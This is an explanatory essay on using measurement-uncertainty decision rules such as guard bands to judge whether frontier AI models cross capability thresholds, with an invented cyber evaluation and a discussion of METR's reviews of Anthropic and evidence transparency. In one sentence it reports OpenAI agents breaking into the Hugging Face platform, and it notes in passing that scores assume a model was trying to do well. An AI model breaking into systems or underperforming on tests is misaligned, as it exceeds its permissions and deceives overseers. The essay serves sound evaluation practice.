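Manufacturers and laboratories face this problem whenever they check something against a limit. A chemist may measure slightly less lead in drinking water than the law allows when the true amount is slightly over the limit. JCGM published a guide to such checks, which metrologists call conformity assessment, in 2012, and ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) has the same text. The guide explains how to choose a decision rule, which sets how an evaluator uses a measurement and its uncertainty to reach a verdict.

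### Simple acceptance and guard bands

Under simple acceptance, the easiest rule, a product passes if the estimate is on the right side of the limit. The invented model passes because its estimate, 55.5%, is below 60%. It would also have passed with an estimate of 59.9%, even though there would have been nearly an even chance that the true value was above the threshold. Simple acceptance works well when the measurement error is too small to matter, so laboratories that use it often also set a maximum uncertainty. An uncertainty of 8 points would exceed any sensible maximum for a threshold like this one.

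The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the limit and the highest estimate that passes:

highest estimate that passes = threshold − z × u

Here u is the combined standard uncertainty, and z depends on what chance of a wrong pass the evaluator will accept. For a 5% chance, z is 1.645. This is smaller than the 1.96 used for a 95% interval because only errors in one direction can cause a wrong pass.

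In the invented evaluation, the guard band is 1.645 × 8.0, or about 13 points, so the estimate has to be below 46.8% to pass. The estimate is 55.5%, so the model fails. The estimate is 7.5 points above the raw score of 48% because of the elicitation gap. All else equal, the model would have needed a raw score below about 39% to pass.

| Accepted chance of a wrong pass (invented evaluation) | Guard band | Highest estimate that passes | Highest raw score that passes |
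|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (simple acceptance) | None | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 6.7 points | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| 10% | 10.3 points | 49.7% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 13.2 points | 46.8% | 39.3% |
| 1% | 18.6 points | 41.4% | 33.9% |

A wider guard band prevents more false passes but causes more false alarms, in which a model below the threshold fails. ISO/IEC calls the chance of a false pass the consumer's risk and the chance of a false alarm the producer's risk. The next table shows how often each rule would give the wrong verdict for an assumed value of the solve rate attackers could really get, which the developer doesn't know in practice.

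| True solve rate for attackers (invented evaluation) | Kind of error | Simple acceptance | 13-point guard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | False alarm | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | False alarm | 11% | 66% |
| 65% | False pass | 27% | 1% |
| 70% | False pass | 11% | Under 1% |

With the guard band, a model that is 10 points below the threshold fails two times in three. This is a serious drawback, and it arises because the test is imprecise, not because the rule is unusually strict.

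Failing this rule doesn't prove that the model is above the threshold. To be 95% sure of that, the developer would need an estimate above 73.2%, or a raw score of about 66%. A raw score between 39% and 66% doesn't establish which side of the threshold the model is on, so the verdict depends on whether safety or danger has to be proven.

Other fields differ in which side bears the burden of proof. JCGM gives the example of police using radar to enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h. The radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, so they ticket only drivers measured at 107 km/h or more. A developer that held back a model only after testers had proved it dangerous would be putting the burden of proof on the testers, just as this rule puts it on the police.

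The assumed distribution of errors can also change the verdict. *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a summary of guidance for chemists, gives an example in which the limit is 2 nanograms per gram and the laboratory must be 95% sure before it declares a violation. A sample that reads 3.3 complies under a lopsided (lognormal) distribution, which puts the cut-off at 3.6, but fails under a bell curve, which puts it at about 3.2. In the invented evaluation, replacing the uniform distribution for the gap with an exponential one that has the same average would lower the required raw score from about 39% to between 34% and 35%. The developer should therefore choose both the distribution and the accepted chance of error before it sees the score.

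Better testing narrows the guard band. Suppose the developer had spread its 500 attempts over 100 families, used five different wordings, and run further tests that justified a gap of only 0 to 8 points. The estimate for a raw score of 48% would then be 52%, with a standard uncertainty of 4.4 points. The upper limit would be 59.3%, so the model would just pass. Developers therefore have more reason to measure carefully under a guard band than under simple acceptance, where the size of the uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict.

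### "Cannot be ruled out"

Few AI developers publish a guard band, but some have achieved the same effect with a rule stated in words. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not shown that the model did. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 for similar reasons.

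A rule of this kind puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a guard band does, but doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be. In the invented evaluation, the developer is 71% sure that the model is below the threshold. That is enough to rule the threshold out under a 70% standard but not under a 95% standard, so two developers could both promise to act on any threshold they "cannot rule out" and treat identical results differently.

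Other tests have come closer to simple acceptance. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, Anthropic compared that figure directly with its rule-out threshold of 0.6, with no margin for error on either side.

Developers also write some of the burden of proof into the threshold itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

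"Plausibly" sets a low bar for the cause, so the threshold can be crossed even when there is doubt about whether AI is responsible. The summary has no similar qualifier for the speed-up. If the measured speed-up is 1.9 but the true value might be 2.3, readers can't tell from the summary whether the threshold counts as crossed. A policy could remove the ambiguity by adding a clause such as "unless we are at least 90% sure that the factor is below two".

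### The safety margin in the EU's Code

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a broader version of the guard band. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

Under the Code, a company that signs must define tiers of risk, chiefly by what a model can do, and decide whether each risk is acceptable. The comparison has to include a safety margin. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for three kinds of limitation, change or uncertainty:

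- in the sources of risk, for instance if the model's abilities improve after the assessment
- in the assessment, for instance if testers failed to bring out everything the model can do (under-elicitation), or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- in the safeguards, for instance if somebody gets round them

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it, so a signatory could argue for 2 points or 20. But it does require signatories to describe the margin when they justify releasing a model, so a regulator can at least question it.

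A developer can use the error budget to choose the size of the margin. In the invented evaluation, the 95% rule requires the raw score to be at least 20.7 points below the threshold, with 7.5 points for the elicitation gap and 13.2 for the guard band. Without the gap, the same rule would require only 11.1 points, so under-elicitation accounts for 9.6 points of the margin, and sampling, wording and grading account for the rest. A developer that has already included the gap in its budget should not add another margin for under-elicitation, because that would count it twice.

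The budget covers only the assessment. Improvements after release need either an extra margin or an expiry date. Doubt about safeguards belongs in the risk estimate, because it doesn't affect what the model can do without safeguards.

### Who should bear the doubt

When a test is inconclusive, either the developer accepts extra costs for a danger that may not exist, or everyone else accepts a danger that may. The choice depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the chance that the model is above the threshold, it makes sense to treat it as above when:

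cost of a false pass / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p

At the invented 29%, the right-hand side is about 2.4, so passing the model would be reasonable only if a false pass were less than about 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. A rule that accepts a 5% chance of a wrong pass is appropriate when a false pass is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, and simple acceptance is appropriate when the two are equally harmful.

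For thresholds that concern catastrophes, the consequences of error alone favour putting the burden of proof on the developer. A false pass mainly harms people who had no say in the release, while a false alarm mainly harms the developer, which can reverse it after more testing. The developer controls the model, the testing budget and much of the evidence, so it is best able to reduce the doubt. If doubt counted in its favour, it could pass by testing less. Because the elicitation gap can only make a model look weaker than it is, an evaluation that ignores the gap already favours the developer.

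One argument against the rule is that some doubt can never be removed. METR, for example, could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities even with some of its hardest tasks. If every strong model fails the rule, the verdict does not show which ones are dangerous, and staff may come to treat "cannot rule out" as a formality. False alarms also harm people outside the company. Safeguards against hacking hinder people who defend networks and, as with Claude Fable 5.1, can interfere with harmless command-line work. A careful developer may also lose customers to a less careful one, in which case its caution does little to reduce the total risk. Cotra wants common technical standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI, and argues that they would have to apply uniformly across the industry, including internationally.

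These objections are better arguments for adjusting the response than for shifting the burden. A safeguard whose downsides are a twentieth as large as the harm it would prevent is worth having at a 5% chance of danger. Keeping a model off the market has much larger downsides, so a developer may reasonably want a higher probability before doing that. A policy could have more than one trigger, for example extra monitoring and stricter filters above 5%, and restricted access above 25%. The 29% in the invented evaluation would trigger both. The developer should also state in advance what evidence would let a model pass, so that the lower trigger doesn't become a formality. If the developer can't think of any, the test can't serve its purpose in the policy.

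### Low risk and a crossed threshold

Risk can be rated low even when a model may have crossed a warning threshold. In its November 2026 reviews of Anthropic, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research with Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible, because a warning threshold is useful only if it is crossed before the risk becomes high. If a developer concludes that the threshold has not been crossed because the risk is low, it loses the early warning. A report should therefore give separate verdicts on the threshold and the risk, each with its own evidence.

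The published evidence does not settle whether Anthropic's models are improving at more than twice their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's larger assessment, which found that the company's capabilities index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors have roughly the shape the interval suggests, the chance that the true factor exceeds two is about 40%. The one-sided 95% limits would be about 1.6 and 2.6, so neither limit could show whether the factor was above or below two.

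That interval is too narrow in any case. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Using models from every developer gave a factor of 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

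The measurement and the threshold also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in METR's baseline period, a doubling relative to that baseline would be less than a doubling relative to the policy's. METR listed a slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

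People therefore drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed it. With a decision rule fixed in advance, they would at least have been answering the same question.

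### When readers cannot see the evidence

METR based its judgement on more than the index. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

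Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said they protected commercially sensitive details. METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers now rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for the report to come out at all, and suggests that Congress ask to see the full version. But hidden evidence need not be decisive. METR writes that much of what it saw "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it.

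Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued against relying on such judgements in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is so young that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore recommends that outside evaluators concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had answered a hard scientific question correctly.

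Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods in enough detail to test them, since legal and social barriers make it hard to share those details privately. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge whether an evaluator was thorough or lenient, which they can't do if it publishes only a verdict.

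The last point matters most for stating confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks from the published evidence that there is a 40% chance that a company has crossed a threshold. An evaluator with private access then reports that it has. If this evaluator would report a crossing 80% of the time when there was one and 20% of the time when there wasn't, the reader's estimate should rise to 73%. If the second rate were 60%, the estimate should rise only to 47%. Without seeing how the evaluator handles evidence, the reader can't tell which estimate to use.

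Cotra's first benefit also explains why companies resist transparency, since publications that teach rivals better safety methods would also teach them faster research methods. For evidence about monitoring or alignment training, the gain in safety may well outweigh the help to competitors. The conflict is sharpest when the danger being measured is rapid progress, because the best evidence of it may show how to achieve it. Cotra accepts that complete transparency is impossible. For example, METR released an appendix on methods with its investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code.

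An evaluator that has to withhold evidence can still state how that affects its conclusion, as METR has done in several ways. At the start of its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies' redactions hid nothing that mattered to its findings. Readers can therefore treat the published argument as essentially complete. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that most of its key evidence was missing. In May 2026, METR gave two verdicts on Anthropic's rating for automated research, one based on the evidence in Anthropic's report and one based on everything METR knew.

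Giving two verdicts is the most useful of these practices because it separates what readers can check from what they have to take on trust. An evaluator could write, "On the published evidence, we put the chance that the company has crossed the threshold at 40%. With the evidence we cannot publish, we put it at 65%." These figures are invented, but a pair like this would show the direction and size of the unpublished evidence's effect. When even the direction is confidential, the evaluator can say so. Confidence ratings also need to be given in pairs, since an evaluator may have moderate confidence in a conclusion that outsiders should hold with low confidence.

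Readers also need to know about anything that could have influenced the evaluator. Bot Mutiny lists what METR disclosed in November. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. None of these facts shows that the conclusion is wrong, but readers have little else to help them decide how far to trust an opaque judgement.

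### A template and a model statement

A complete statement of a result has seven parts. The right-hand column shows what the developer in the invented evaluation would put in each.

| Part | What it should contain | Invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The exact quantity, including the resources it assumes | Solve rate on tasks of this kind for three experienced testers with a month and 200 million tokens per attempt |
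| Estimate and interval | The raw score, the best estimate and a labelled interval | 48%; 55.5%; 95% coverage interval of 40% to 71% |
| Budget | Every source of error, its size and how the evaluator found it | Tasks and luck 5.7 points, wording 3.0, grading 2.0, elicitation gap 4.3 |
| Likelihood | The chance of exceeding the threshold, as a number with a term | 29% (unlikely) |
| Confidence | A rating of the evidence, with reasons | Low, because the range for the gap is a judgement |
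| What would change the judgement | Results that would reverse it, and when the evaluator will look | Evidence that attackers could gain much less, or more, than 15 points |
| Decision rule | The rule, when the evaluator fixed it, and the verdict under it | Below the threshold only if 95% sure; not met |

The date in the last row is as important as the rule. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing the score can nearly always find one that the model passes. In the invented evaluation, the model would pass under a rule that accepts a 30% chance of a wrong pass. Thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold may be right when the old one proves badly designed, but the next report should give the verdict under both versions so that readers can see whether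 the change affected the outcome.

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories similarly state what would change their judgement, by describing the foreseeable conditions in which their justification for a release would no longer hold.

Here is a poor statement of the invented result:

> The model's solve rate on our cyber evaluation was 48%, well below our 60% threshold. Some uncertainty remains, but we found no evidence that the model has reached the threshold, and we assess the risk as very low.

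The score and the threshold are both correct, but the developer compared what its own staff achieved with a threshold meant for skilled attackers. A better scaffold could close the margin described as "well below". The phrase "no evidence that" would be just as true if the developer had run no tests. The vague mention of uncertainty gives readers a reason to distrust the figure without telling them how far off it might be. The developer then goes from the model's ability to a "very low" risk without an argument connecting the two.

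A better version is longer, but its first paragraph can stand alone in a summary:

> We are applying the extra safeguards that our cyber threshold requires, because we could not show that this model is below it. We estimate a 29% chance (unlikely) that a skilled attacker could exceed the threshold, which is a solve rate of 60% on tasks of this kind. A skilled attacker here means three experienced testers with a month and 200 million tokens per attempt. Using our own methods, the model succeeded in 48% of attempts on 100 tasks from 20 families. We estimate that a skilled attacker could reach 55.5%, with a 95% coverage interval of 40% to 71%. We have low confidence in this estimate because it assumes that an attacker could gain 0 to 15 points through better prompts, tools or training. Our head of testing chose that range before the evaluation, using results from other models. With no gain,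 the chance of exceeding the threshold would be 4%. With a gain of up to 30 points, it would be 61%. The budget on the next page lists the other sources of error. Before testing, we decided to treat the model as below the threshold only if we could be 95% sure. That required an upper limit under 60%, and ours was 69%. The estimate also assumes that the model was trying to do well. We tested on practice systems, and we do not know how well the results predict attacks on real companies. Within three months, we will repeat the tasks with larger token budgets and ask a second team to improve the scaffold. We will then publish a new estimate, whether it is higher or lower.

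The developer's best estimate is still below the threshold, and it doesn't claim that the model is dangerous. A reader who thinks attackers could gain more than 15 points can see how the answer would change. A journalist who copies only the opening paragraph will get both the decision and the probability right.

A statement about withheld evidence would go after the paragraph on confidence. It could read, "We have left out the descriptions of four tasks because they would help attackers. The estimate includes the scores on those tasks and would change by less than one point without them."

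### What a reviewer should look for

Some faults are easy to miss because every number in the report may be correct.

| Fault | Why it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The report compares a raw score with a threshold meant for attackers | The comparison assumes an elicitation gap of zero | An estimate that includes the gap, or a table of results for several gaps |
| The verdict has no decision rule | Nobody can tell whether a slightly different score would have changed it | The rule and the accepted chance of a wrong pass |
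| The developer wrote the rule, or chose the range for the gap, after seeing the score | It may have picked whatever gave the result it wanted | A dated record from before the test |
| "No evidence that the model exceeds the threshold" | A weak test finds no evidence either | The highest value that the test could rule out |
| "We cannot rule out" with no probability | The phrase fits a chance of 2% and one of 70% | A number, or at least a range |
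| A low risk rating stands in for a verdict on the threshold | An early warning threshold can be crossed while risk is still low | Separate verdicts on the threshold and the risk |
| The score comes from a model with its safeguards on, but the threshold concerns ability | Someone who gets past the safeguards will do better | Results without safeguards, and separate evidence on how well the safeguards work |
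| The margin includes the same doubt twice | The result looks more cautious than the stated rule, and nobody can tell by how much | A budget that shows where each point of the margin comes from |
| The conclusion relies on evidence that readers cannot see | Readers may mistake trust in the evaluator for knowledge of the facts | One verdict with the hidden evidence and one without it |
| The wording in the summary is stronger than in the body | Most people read only the summary | The same sentence in both places |

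Reviewers should also ask how many times the developer ran the test. Suppose a developer tests five successive versions of a model, all exactly at the threshold, and releases the first that passes. If each test has a 5% chance of a wrong pass and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 23%. The chance of a wrong pass also rises when a developer changes the scaffold, grader or task set and retests until the model passes. Errors shared by all the tests, such as a wrong guess about the elicitation gap, make the results less independent, so five passes are much weaker evidence than they seem. A report should therefore list every run that could have changed the verdict, including those the model failed.
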